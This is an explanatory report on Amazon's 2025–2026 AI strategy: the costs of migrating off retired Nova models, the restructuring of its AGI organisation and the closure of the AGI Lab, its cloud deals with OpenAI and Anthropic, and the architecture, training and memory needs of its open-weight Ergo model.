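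Ergo can cost less than the table shows, because other companies host it too. On 3 December the lowest price was $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), which would make the monthly bill $144. On Bedrock, Ergo costs $0.03 per million tokens for input that AWS has recently processed and stored. If 80 million of the company's input tokens were such repeats, its Bedrock bill for Ergo would fall to about $82. AWS can also store repeated input for Nova models, but only up to 20,000 tokens.

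The comparison assumes that all three models use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. Models split text into tokens differently, and some write longer answers. Reasoning often makes the biggest difference, because AWS charges for the reasoning tokens of both Nova 2 Lite and Ergo even though customers cannot see them.

In Bien's test, Ergo used 28,156 output tokens and Claude 22,856, although Ergo's final text was 10% shorter. One style check used 4,749 tokens to produce about 300 visible ones. Ergo also needed more rounds to check the same number of web links, which adds input tokens because an agent typically resends the earlier conversation each round. The job still cost at most 35 cents with Ergo, compared with $1.04 with Claude, because Ergo's prices were much lower.

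Moving from Premier should save money even with a lot of reasoning. With the same input, Nova 2 Lite would have to produce 188 million output tokens, more than nine times as many as Premier, to match Premier's $500 bill. Ergo would have to produce 133 million. Nova 2 Lite could more easily lose its price advantage over Ergo. If reasoning raised Nova 2 Lite's output from 20 million to 52 million tokens, its bill would match Ergo's $160 in the table, although Ergo's reasoning would probably raise its bill as well.

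The same move is expensive for customers of the first Nova Lite. AWS has not scheduled that model for removal but recommends Nova 2 Lite as a "direct upgrade". The example company would pay $10.80 a month for the old model and $80 for the new one.

### What customers have reported

There is little public evidence about how these migrations went. The customers named in AWS's March guide were satisfied with Nova 2 Lite, but AWS chose them and does not identify any as a former user of a retired model.

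Siemens uses Nova 2 Lite for its company-wide search. AWS reports that search speed improved by 300% and costs fell by 70% compared with Siemens's previous language model, which AWS does not name. The security company Trellix uses Nova 2 Lite to sort alerts. It reported no failures in calling tools, a 39% improvement in classifying threats, and responses 3.4 times as detailed. AWS does not give the number of alerts in the test or the accuracy before the change. If the more detailed responses were also longer, Trellix paid for more output tokens.

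AWS also tested Nova 2 Lite in AWS Transform, its product for modernising old software, where the model made tool calling up to 60% more efficient. But AWS Transform uses several models and sends each one the tasks that suit it, so a company that used Premier for everything would not necessarily see the same gain.

No named customer seems to have described replacing Canvas or Reel.

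## How did Amazon reorganise its AI teams?

Amazon formed its AGI organisation in 2023, largely under managers from its Alexa voice assistant business, and added staff from two startups the following year. In December 2025 it put the organisation under Peter DeSantis, who also runs its chip and quantum computing work. By the end of July 2026, the heads of the AGI organisation and of its San Francisco lab had both left, and Amazon had cut jobs and was closing the San Francisco site. Amazon kept Frontier Model Research (FMR), the team that later released Ergo.

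### An organisation built from Alexa

Rohit Prasad joined Amazon in 2013 and was the head scientist behind Alexa from its early days. In mid-2023 Amazon made him senior vice president and head scientist for artificial general intelligence, according to GeekWire. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the previous November, and Fortune describes Prasad's appointment as part of a scramble to build a competitive language model that could also revive Alexa.

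The organisation's name is misleading, since AGI usually means a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence and, as GeekWire pointed out, this group always concentrated on frontier models. Prasad objected to people in Silicon Valley treating AGI as "some kind of a god power" and talked about general systems that customers could specialise.

Wayt (2025) found in *Amazon Org Chart* that Prasad, who came from Alexa himself, had brought eight of his ten direct reports from there. His organisation ran both the Nova models and the AI behind Alexa, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025), so it had to serve a consumer product as well as AWS's business customers.

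### Adept, Covariant and the AGI Lab

Amazon brought in outside researchers through two deals in 2024. In June it hired David Luan, chief executive of Adept, along with four other co-founders and some of the company's staff. Adept built AI agents that could use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. Luan had run research and engineering at OpenAI for three years and led Google's work on large language models.

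The second deal was with Covariant, a robotics startup. Amazon hired three of its co-founders, including the chief scientist, Pieter Abbeel, and about a quarter of its staff, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*. It also licensed Covariant's RFM-1, a model that lets robots follow commands given as text or images. Covariant looked after hundreds of robots, while Amazon had more than 750,000.

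Amazon hired the leaders of Adept and Covariant and licensed the startups' technology, and both startups carried on with their remaining employees. Amazon didn't buy Covariant, although The Next Web and 李 both call that deal an acquisition. Such deals are called "acqui-hires". The US Federal Trade Commission has looked into several of them out of concern that large companies use them to avoid merger reviews, and it reportedly examined the Adept deal in 2024, as GeekWire noted.

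In December 2024 Luan and Abbeel announced a new lab, the Amazon AGI SF Lab, usually called the AGI Lab, to develop agents that could act in the digital and physical worlds. Luan ran the lab, and Abbeel was then an Amazon Scholar in robotics. They said they would keep the team small to give each person as much computing power as possible. They wanted to hire a few dozen people, including physicists, mathematicians and specialists in quantitative finance.

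The lab's first major release was Nova Act, the browser agent. Amazon introduced it in March 2025, nine months before making it a full AWS service. Luan said its customers included Hertz, the password manager 1Password and Amazon's own shopping site.

By June 2025 Luan had 15 people reporting to him, 14 of them from Adept, according to Wayt. The AGI organisation had Alexa veterans around Prasad and Adept veterans around Luan. Amazon had clearly not mixed the two groups' managers much in the first year, though an organisation chart can't show how well the groups worked together.

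### DeSantis takes over

In his memo of 17 December 2025, Andy Jassy put the AGI organisation, chips and quantum computing in one group under DeSantis, who would report directly to him. Abbeel became head of frontier model research and continued working with Amazon's robotics team.

DeSantis came from cloud computing and had not worked on AI research. He joined Amazon in 1998 and led EC2, which rents out computing power, when it launched in 2006. In 2015 he led the purchase of Annapurna Labs, which designs Amazon's chips, and he was still managing that team ten years later. He also ran AWS's data centres from 2016 and, from 2021, its computing, storage and database services. The reorganisation put him in charge of the AI models as well as the chips.

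AWS kept the job of selling AI to customers. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, set up seven groups in a separate memo, according to GeekWire, and three of them covered AI services, agents and business applications.

Jassy wrote near the end of his memo that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year. Prasad had given no hint of leaving when GeekWire interviewed him at re:Invent two weeks earlier. Jassy credited him with leading the creation of twelve foundation models, but Fortune noted two years of press coverage suggesting that Amazon's Alexa and AGI work had fallen behind competitors. The public record doesn't show whether that was related to his departure.

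Luan left in February 2026, less than two years after he arrived. He wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted to spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities" and was leaving "to cook up something new". Three other Adept co-founders had already left. Erich Elsen left after only four months and went to the software company Databricks, while Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye went to Meta. Kelsey Szot was the only co-founder still at Amazon. Bryan Silverthorn, another Adept hire, continued to lead research on training agent models.

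DeSantis had been in charge of the AGI work for about two months when Luan resigned, and Luan wrote that the team would be "in great hands" with him. Some later accounts get the order wrong. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* says Amazon handed the work to DeSantis after both Prasad and Luan had left.

### The layoffs and the closure of the AGI Lab

In June 2026 DeSantis told CNBC that he hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year" (quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*). The AGI layoffs came a month later. Reuters reported them first, and Amazon confirmed them on 22 July. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the company was "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization" but did not say how many.

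The cuts affected people who worked on customising models and on post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Barchart's *AMZN Stock Layoffs* also lists data services. The loss of customisation staff is surprising because, soon after taking over, DeSantis said in an interview published by Amazon that Nova Forge was among the products he was most excited about. Amazon hasn't said whether any of those it laid off worked on Forge.

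Amazon gave US employees who lost their jobs 90 days of pay and benefits, help finding work, and temporary health coverage. They were also eligible for severance.

Later the same week, Amazon confirmed a report by The Information that it was closing the AGI organisation's San Francisco site. GeekWire reported that the closure was part of the layoffs and that affected employees could look for other jobs at Amazon.

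Accounts of the layoffs contain several numbers, none of which is the number of AGI jobs cut in July.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Roughly 30,000 | Jobs cut across all of Amazon from late 2025 to July 2026 |
| 16,000 | Jobs cut across all of Amazon in January 2026, included in the 30,000 |
| About 80 | People in the AGI Lab at its largest |
| More than a dozen | Adept hires who left Amazon before the closure |

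The figure of 80 people at the closed site is The Information's figure for the team's peak size. GeekWire repeated it and added that more than a dozen of the Adept hires had since left, but The Next Web, citing GeekWire, calls the site "an 80-person research group". The lab may have replaced those who left, so the number of people there in July is unknown. Some of the people there in July may have found other jobs at Amazon, and the layoffs also reached other parts of the AGI organisation, so the total number laid off could be higher or lower than 80.

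The Next Web wrote on 28 July that it had first covered the lab's closure "months ago", but GeekWire and 李 place the closure in the week of 22 July. The lab was then about 19 months old.

Amazon confirmed that it closed the lab's main office, in San Francisco, but it is less clear whether it closed the whole lab. Most outlets treated the office and the lab as the same thing. However, CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* reports that the lab also had people in Boston, and Amazon's published statements don't mention them. The lab probably no longer exists as a unit, though some of its work continues, because Amazon kept Nova Act on sale and still has to maintain it.

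Amazon had told GeekWire that frontier model research would continue under Abbeel. The Next Web's article on the closure therefore went too far, even at the time, in concluding that Amazon had "stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself".

### What is Frontier Model Research?

FMR is the team that builds Amazon's most advanced model. In his December 2025 memo, Jassy called it "the team that builds the base model" and placed it inside the AGI organisation. A base model is usually the result of pretraining, and other teams can then turn it into finished products.

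It is unclear when Amazon formed FMR. In July 2026 The Next Web described it as a new effort, but Jassy had referred to "our frontier model research team" in a memo seven months earlier, as if the team already existed and was only getting a new leader. That memo is the earliest clear evidence of the team. Amazon may have formed it then, or Abbeel may have taken over people who were already training the Nova models.

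FMR and the Nova teams were both part of DeSantis's group. The transfer of engineers and computing power from Nova to FMR, which Business Insider reported in July, therefore took place within one organisation. Amazon did not have to settle a dispute between separate divisions to do it, and some of the people who moved may have kept similar jobs.

The team's work seems to have grown since the memo. Ergo, which Amazon announced under FMR's name, is a finished model that can reason and carry out long tasks, abilities that require a lot of training beyond a base model. FMR also has its own set of tests, FMR-Bench, based on work from across Amazon's businesses. Either FMR took on the later stages of training, or other teams contributed without being named.

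Amazon hasn't published FMR's size. It can't be inferred from the AGI Lab's 80 people, because the lab was a separate team that Luan deliberately kept small.

### Why put models and chips under one executive?

A model's speed depends partly on the chip it runs on. To write one token for a single user, a language model has to read all the parameters it needs for that token from memory. If it needs 50 gigabytes of parameters per token and the chips can read 5,000 gigabytes a second, it can write at most 100 tokens a second, however fast the chips do arithmetic.

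The model's designers can raise that limit by storing each parameter in half as many bits. This doubles the limit to 200 tokens a second, but it may make the model less accurate, and it works well only if the chip handles the smaller number format efficiently. They can also design the model to use fewer of its parameters for each token. The chip's designers can raise the limit by adding faster memory, but they have to decide this long before anyone trains the model that will use it.

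The model and chip teams need to know each other's plans. DeSantis told Amazon that research on models would influence the company's plans for chips, which "take many years to build". Cheaper and faster chips would also reduce the cost of training large models. One executive oversees both teams and can decide whether to adapt the model to the chip or the chip to the model.

DeSantis said the two teams would be "loosely coupled" rather than merged, so that they could help each other without slowing each other down.

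Ergo is the first result of the reorganisation. It writes more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, and 2,200 when Amazon adds the new Trainium3SR, according to Millward. But the reorganisation doesn't fully explain those speeds. Amazon had already released Trainium3 when DeSantis took over the models, so FMR had to design Ergo around an existing chip. Trainium3SR arrived only a year later, which is a short time to develop a new chip, so Amazon had probably started work on it before the reorganisation. Models will have more influence on the chips that Amazon releases in several years.

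Designing a model for one company's chips can also make it harder for customers to run elsewhere. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), wrote that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily customers could run it themselves at first.

Other companies' models will also benefit from Amazon's chips. Anthropic has agreed to train its models on Trainium, and DeSantis said at re:Invent 2026 that Amazon would adapt its partners' models to Trainium3SR. If Amazon does this well, FMR will have to compete with these models on the same hardware.

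## Why did Amazon concentrate on one model?

Amazon has not explained why it stopped developing particular Nova models. Commentators suggest several reasons, and the evidence is strongest for a shortage of computing power. Amazon also earns so much from hosting other developers' models and selling chips that it could afford to drop some of its own models. The evidence for weak demand and high running costs is thin, mostly because Amazon publishes little about Nova's sales and costs.

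"One model" is also a slight exaggeration, since Amazon kept developing Sonic alongside Pieter Abbeel's project.

### What Amazon says

In its July statement, Amazon cited only customers' needs, but it was more specific when it released Ergo. Mzekandaba reported that AWS said customers wanted a model from Amazon, and particularly an open-weight model from an American provider. In *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, Fried (2026) reported that Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, described Ergo as the first model from a new "production line" that Amazon had started building about 11 months earlier.

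According to Wood's dates, the move began around January 2026, after Peter DeSantis took charge of the models and before the first Legacy notices in March. This timing supports the view that the December reorganisation led to the retirements.

However, Wood was explaining why Amazon built Ergo, not why it dropped other models. A company can want an American open-weight model for programming and still sell a video generator. The two decisions are connected only if Amazon lacked the people or computing power to do both.

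### Was computing power too scarce?

The Next Web and 李 both make that connection. According to The Next Web, Rohit Prasad had spread Amazon's efforts across text, image and video models, and DeSantis then concentrated talent and "scarce compute" on fewer projects. Splitting a fixed supply of chips among projects makes each model take longer to train. If a run takes three months on all of a company's research chips, it takes about fifteen months on a fifth of them, and by then competitors have released better models.

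AWS had more demand than it could meet. In the first quarter of 2026, customers had already reserved nearly all of its Trainium3 chips, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. By October, they had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of 2027, according to Bishop's *Amazon earnings preview* (2026). Andy Jassy told investors that month that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (roughly 6,000 a day) and that customers were "gobbling it up".

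That remark comes from D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, which also gives Amazon's spending. Amazon made $128 billion of capital investments in 2025. In February 2026 it planned to invest $200 billion that year, and it raised the forecast to $220 billion in July and kept it there in October. The total includes robots and satellites as well as data centres. Futurum Group's *Amazon Q2 2026* attributes the July increase mainly to higher memory prices, and also to demand for AI and AWS, so some of the extra $20 billion bought no additional computing.

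With a budget that size, Amazon could have given the Nova teams more chips, but AWS could not rent out any chip those teams were using. In the third quarter, AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, or about 39 cents per dollar (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026). That is an average across all AWS services, so the profit on AI chips may differ. Amazon was also short of cash, having spent $42.4 billion more on equipment than its operations brought in over the twelve months to September.

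The shortage explains why Amazon had to choose, but not why it chose as it did, since it could have kept Omni and dropped Nova 2 Lite, for example. The shortage is well documented, and Business Insider's unnamed sources said that Amazon moved computing power from Nova to Abbeel's team. The claim that the shortage caused this move is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Did customers want Nova?

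Amazon publishes no revenue figure for Nova, and the few usage figures it has given are hard to interpret.

Jassy called Nova the "second most popular foundation model in Bedrock" in remarks reproduced by TipRanks, apparently from the earnings call of summer 2025. Popularity could mean customers, requests or tokens, and the second most popular model may be far behind the first. In October 2026 Amazon said Nova had more than 50,000 customers. Anthropic had announced in April that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock. A developer who tried Nova Micro once counts the same in these figures as a bank that sends it millions of documents, and many companies probably appear in both.

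Customers did use Nova, but the market around it grew extremely fast in 2026, so Nova may have lost a lot of market share without losing customers. Spending on Bedrock rose 170% from one quarter to the next in the period that MarketBeat covers. According to Fortune (2026), an analyst noted on the July earnings call that customers spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. 鲍 reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (roughly, "Cash flow 'burned through'! Amazon's earnings call") that by the third quarter, Fortune 500 companies were spending almost seven times as much on Bedrock as a year before. Amazon doesn't break this growth down by model, but some of it probably came from OpenAI's models, which AWS added to Bedrock that year.

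Weak sales can't explain why all four models are on the list, because Omni never went on general sale and Amazon had no sales figures for it.

### Running costs and cheaper competitors

The Next Web says Amazon's models were expensive to run, which is plausible for Premier, but Amazon has published no running costs. High costs would matter to Amazon mainly if its prices did not cover them, or if it could earn more by using the same machines for something else. The second case would be another effect of the chip shortage.

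Competition from cheaper models is better documented. Fried describes Amazon as joining Microsoft and others in competing to sell businesses capable AI at low prices. Besides the Chinese models, American companies could choose open-weight models from Nvidia, Meta and the startups Arcee AI and Reflection. These alternatives limited what Amazon could charge for a model that wasn't among the best, and Amazon had worsened its position by raising prices with Nova 2.

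This explains Ergo's low price and open weights well, but not the loss of Canvas and Reel, because a cheap model for writing software does not compete with an image generator.

### How much does Amazon earn from other developers?

Amazon has made similar deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. In each deal, Amazon invests in the developer, and the developer commits to spending a larger sum on AWS. GeekWire called this "the same playbook with both of the world's top AI labs".

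OpenAI's agreement, announced on 27 February, added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract, which gives the $138 billion in press reports (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's April announcement gave "more than $100 billion" over ten years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a more exact minimum of $110.0 billion, based on the filing. The table also uses EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) for the amount Amazon has invested in Anthropic.

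| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to AWS | $138 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Period | Eight years for the newer $100 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Computing capacity, by power use | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| Amazon's investment | $15 billion at first, and $35 billion more if certain conditions were met | $18 billion by June 2026, with up to $15 billion more available |

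Anthropic must pay its minimum commitment whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Spread evenly, Anthropic's commitment is $11 billion a year, and the newer part of OpenAI's is $12.5 billion. Together they equal about an eighth of AWS's annual sales rate in September, which was $184 billion.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to AWS look less impressive given Amazon's investments in the two companies. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, more than a third of what OpenAI will spend on AWS, and up to $33 billion in Anthropic. They can spend that money on anything, but it makes their commitments easier to afford.

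Amazon also gains when Anthropic becomes more valuable. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded a $53.4 billion gain on its Anthropic investments, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That is three times AWS's operating profit in the following quarter. Such gains depend on Anthropic's valuation, however, and could reverse. A customer who chooses Claude over Nova pays AWS and may also raise the value of Amazon's investment.

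Amazon's chip and AI businesses were also each bringing in more than $25 billion a year by the second quarter, though neither figure separates out Nova. By the first quarter, customers had promised to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium chips, which Amazon plans to offer outside AWS by the end of 2027.

All this shows that Amazon could withdraw Nova models without much financial risk, but not that this was why it withdrew them. If hosting had been the whole explanation, Amazon could have stopped building large models, but it went on to train Ergo.

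### The case that Amazon does not need its own frontier model

On 30 July, two days after Business Insider's report, Jassy told analysts that Amazon could "have a wildly successful business" without a frontier model of its own, because no single model would "rule the world".

On the October call, Jassy predicted that within two or three years, six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of the work customers want done. He expected the models to differ in price, speed and what they do best, and most customers to use several. As an example, he cited the software that programmers use to build AI. Google's TensorFlow led at first and many people expected it to dominate, but PyTorch is now much bigger. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy thought Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's core service.

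Jassy has a commercial interest in this prediction, since Bedrock's selling point is a choice of models, but the results so far support it. Amazon (2026) announced that AWS's sales rose by 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years. This growth came before Ergo's release and in the same quarter that AWS switched off Canvas and Reel.

But the TensorFlow example can also support building a model. If early leaders often lose their place, a late entrant has a chance of becoming one of the six to eight.

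### The case for building one anyway

Amazon's suppliers can also be its rivals. Anthropic's filing names Amazon as both a cloud provider and a competitor. Anthropic also sells Claude through Google and Microsoft, and has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, more than it has promised Amazon. Its commitment to buy computing from AWS does not require it to keep its prices on Bedrock low. Google owns both a cloud business and a leading model, Gemini, so a company that chooses Gemini may move other work to Google too.

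The dependence is mutual, because cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Still, AWS has promised a lot of capacity to a customer whose own income is less certain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, while its computing bills are fixed. Anthropic was in no immediate trouble at the end of September, when it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, roughly twice its total commitments for the following year.

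Amazon's own model reduces these risks only a little. It gives customers an alternative if Anthropic raises its prices, but only for work that Ergo can do well enough. It would not replace Anthropic's $11 billion a year.

Amazon needs AI for Alexa, its shopping site, its warehouses and its programmers. If it uses its own models, it doesn't have to pay another developer's profit margin or wait for that developer to add a feature. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) interprets the strategy as an effort to build models that are good enough, and open enough, for Amazon and its customers, even if they don't beat OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Amazon did test Ergo on tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design.

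Amazon's agreement with OpenAI weakens this argument. The two companies are developing customised models for Amazon's consumer products, to be used alongside Nova, so Amazon evidently did not think it had to build everything itself. Ergo is also an odd choice for Alexa because it handles only English text. It is more useful to Amazon's programmers and office staff.

In his December 2025 memo, which Amazon published, Jassy cited the advantages of "optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". An in-house model team can share its plans with the chip designers early, so that chips and models can be designed together.

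However, Amazon does not depend entirely on its own model for this. In April Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, and Jassy credited the two companies with developing Amazon's chips together. Amazon also told Herrera that it had used a mix of chips, not only Trainium, for the later stages of Ergo's training. Having its own model mainly gives Amazon more control, since Anthropic also uses Google's chips and decides for itself what to build.

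Wood told Fried there was a "gap" for a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and some companies would rather not use them. AWS also sells Chinese models, so it can supply customers whether or not they are willing to use those.

Other American developers already offered open-weight models, so the gap was in quality. Amazon's published results support Wood on that point, at least for programming, but Amazon has released no figures on how many customers asked for such a model. The day after Ergo's release, Amazon announced another way for customers to run AI in their own buildings, with AWS installing and operating equipment there to run Claude. Amazon aims this offer at governments and regulated industries (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). Unlike companies that download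 Ergo, those customers will still depend on AWS.

Fried adds that open weights make commercial sense because Amazon can give the model away and still make money by running it. Companies that only build models don't have that option. However, other hosts can also run Ergo, and some charge slightly less than AWS. Amazon will keep most of this business only if its chips let it run Ergo faster or more cheaply than its competitors can.

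### What the analysts thought

The analysts who spoke to Herrera at the time of re:Invent thought the strategy was sensible but not ambitious. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy said Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency, and that "they had to take a step backwards to take more steps forwards". Mike Gualtieri of Forrester saw Ergo as a non-Chinese open-weight model that Amazon could use to attract customers, but he did not think it put Amazon ahead of its rivals.

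Both judged Amazon's strategy from its announcements and were not reporting what its managers discussed. Anderson's view fits the order of events, because Amazon withdrew its most expensive Nova text model months before it had a new one to sell. It also fits Amazon's history in retail, where Herrera notes that the company succeeded through efficiency and low prices.

Herrera also writes that Amazon's AI strategy "has lacked some focus over the years", and that investors wanted to know what that strategy was. They had reason to ask, because most of this year's $220 billion in capital spending is going into AWS, and Amazon expects its capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027, according to 鲍. Dropping four Nova models probably saved little by comparison. The choice mattered more because it freed chips and researchers for Abbeel's team.

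## What is Ergo, the model that came out of the new effort?

Ergo is a language model Amazon built for programming and multi-step office work. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 5% of them for each token, so it runs much faster and more cheaply than its size suggests. Companies can download it for free and use it in commercial products. Running it requires several of the most powerful data-centre chips, and larger companies need a separate contract with Amazon to sell access to it.

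It is almost certainly the model that Business Insider's sources forecast in July, since it came from the same team at the same event.

The July reports called the coming model a flagship, but Amazon opens its announcement by calling Ergo "a fast, cost-effective frontier open-weights model". More models will probably follow, since Matt Wood described Ergo as the first from a new "production line" and Amazon numbers it 1.0. Amazon built its training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months, according to Paul (2026) in *Amazon launches Ergo*.

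Coverage of re:Invent 2026 concentrated on Ergo and new chips, and it is unclear whether AWS also announced a new Nova model there.

### What Ergo is for

Amazon calls Ergo an "agentic reasoning model". In an agent, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model marks the task as complete.

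In Amazon's demonstrations, Ergo worked from a single prompt with no further help. It used a 31-word prompt to write a web page for playing chess against the computer, including castling and draws by repetition. The program's counts of possible moves matched the standard counts exactly, a demanding test because one mishandled rule changes the totals. Ergo also sorted a weekend's worth of customer support email. Amazon chose these examples, so they are weak evidence of how often Ergo fails.

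### How a mixture of experts works

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

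Ergo has 256 of these experts and one more that every token uses, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. For each token, a layer works as follows:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context.
2. A small network called the router scores the 256 experts for this token.
3. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the other 248 do nothing.
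4. The shared expert processes the token too. It can learn patterns that are useful everywhere, so the other experts don't each have to learn them.
5. The layer combines the outputs, giving more weight to the experts that the router preferred, and passes the result to the next layer. That layer makes its own choice.

"Expert" is a slightly misleading name, since nobody assigns the networks subjects such as law or Python. The router and the experts learn together during training, and the resulting division of labour is often hard to describe. It can be very fine-grained, because there are about 410 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 256.

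Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5%, for each token. This is higher than the 3.1% of experts that each token uses (8 of 256) because every token also uses attention, the shared expert and some other parts. If the 256 experts are all the same size, they hold about 1.08 trillion parameters in total, and each token uses about 34 billion of those. The parts that every token uses hold the other 21 billion or so.

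Developers use this design because it gives a model more capacity for the same computing budget, as Wojdyla (2026) explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*. A dense model with 1.1 trillion parameters would need about 20 times as much arithmetic per token as Ergo.

But the design doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. It also makes training harder, since the router can send too many tokens to the same expert. Wojdyla describes this problem in Marin 535B, an open model about half Ergo's size. Its developers capped the number of tokens each expert could take, so the system dropped 3.4% of the router's assignments.

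Ergo's number of experts is not unusual for a 2026 model. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin uses 8 of 384 experts, and *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) reports that the largest models have nearly 900 per layer.

### A conservative design with two unusual parts

Xie and colleagues call Ergo's architecture "very conservative" and find no innovations in it that postdate DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. They mean this partly as praise, because they think FMR was right to focus on its training data instead. A team building its first training system also has good reason to avoid untested designs.

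They point out two exceptions. The first is ReLU², a formula inside the experts that turns every negative number into zero and squares every positive one, so −3 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 4. Most open models use SwiGLU, a more elaborate formula that needs an extra set of parameters. ReLU² is simpler to compute, and chips can skip some of the work on the zeros.

The second concerns how the layers pass on their results. In a transformer, each layer usually adds its output to a running total, and the numbers can grow from layer to layer until training becomes unstable. Ergo has a gate that mixes the old total with the new output while keeping their variance (spread) constant. If two uncorrelated quantities each have a variance of 1, mixing them with weights *a* and *b* gives a variance of *a*² + *b*², so weights of 0.8 and 0.6 keep it at 1.

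Ergo also rescales its numbers at many other points. This keeps training stable and makes it easier to store the model with fewer bits per parameter, which matters a lot for a model this large.

### Attention over a million tokens

Ergo's context window is 1,048,576 tokens, according to TrustList, and using a window of that size takes a lot of memory and time. A model stores numbers for every token it has read in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. A standard transformer reads this cache every time it writes a token. The longer the text, the more memory and time each new token takes, as Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* explains. The problem is greatest for agents because they build up long histories of files, commands and results.

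Ergo reduces the memory needed for long contexts by using a sliding window in three out of every four attention layers, so those layers take in only the most recent tokens. The fourth covers the whole text, so a function defined 800,000 tokens earlier can still influence the answer. Dial describes the same three-to-one pattern in Marin, with a window of 2,048 tokens. With a window of that size, Ergo's cache for a full million-token context would be about a quarter as large as if every layer covered the whole text.

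Ergo also uses grouped-query attention. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, which in older designs each had their own part of the cache. In Ergo, each group of heads shares one part, which shrinks the cache further.

### How Amazon trained it

Paul reports that Amazon pretrained Ergo on large clusters of GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia sells) in AWS's data centres, and did part of the later training on its own Trainium chips. Amazon therefore still relied on the kind of chip it is trying to compete with for pretraining, the most demanding part of the work. It can't have done the main training on Trainium3SR, which only runs finished models, although Mzekandaba writes that it "built" Ergo using that system.

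Amazon compared Ergo's base model with Kimi K2 Base and put its computing efficiency at 19.6 times Kimi's for code and 5.9 times for documents. These figures probably compare how much computing power each model needed to reach the same quality. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, dates from 2025, and its successor, Kimi K3, was already out by August 2026. Some of Ergo's advantage presumably reflects a year of progress across the industry. A comparison with K3 would be more informative about FMR's methods.

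### How much memory it needs

Computers normally store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 1.1 trillion parameters take up 2.2 terabytes (TB). Amazon publishes Ergo in this format and in two compressed ones, and TrustList gives the file sizes.

| Format | Bits per parameter | Simple estimate | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 2.2 TB | 2.22 TB |
| MXFP8 | 8 | 1.1 TB | 1.17 TB |
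| MXFP4 | 4 | 550 GB | 626 GB |

The 4-bit version is 14% larger than the simple estimate. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so MXFP4 adds a scale factor to every block of 32 parameters to set the range of the numbers in that block. This raises the average to 4.25 bits and the total to about 590 GB. Amazon may also have kept the parts that every token uses at 16 bits, since errors there would affect everything the model writes. That would account for most of the remaining difference.

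It would also explain why Ergo's Hugging Face page lists 598 billion parameters when the model has 1.1 trillion. Hugging Face apparently counts the numbers stored in the file. Two 4-bit parameters fit into one byte, so the experts' 1.08 trillion parameters would count as about 540 billion. The scale factors and the 16-bit parts bring the total to about 600 billion.

Patrick Cornelißen's *Amazon Ergo: Was die Lizenz erlaubt* (roughly, "What the licence allows"; KIberblick, 2026) reports that the smallest version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of its B200 chips, according to the instructions for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. A B200 has 185 gibibytes of usable memory, or about 199 GB, so four of them could hold the file, but with only about 170 GB left for all users' caches and working space. Just loading the 16-bit version would fill eleven B200s and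 part of a twelfth.

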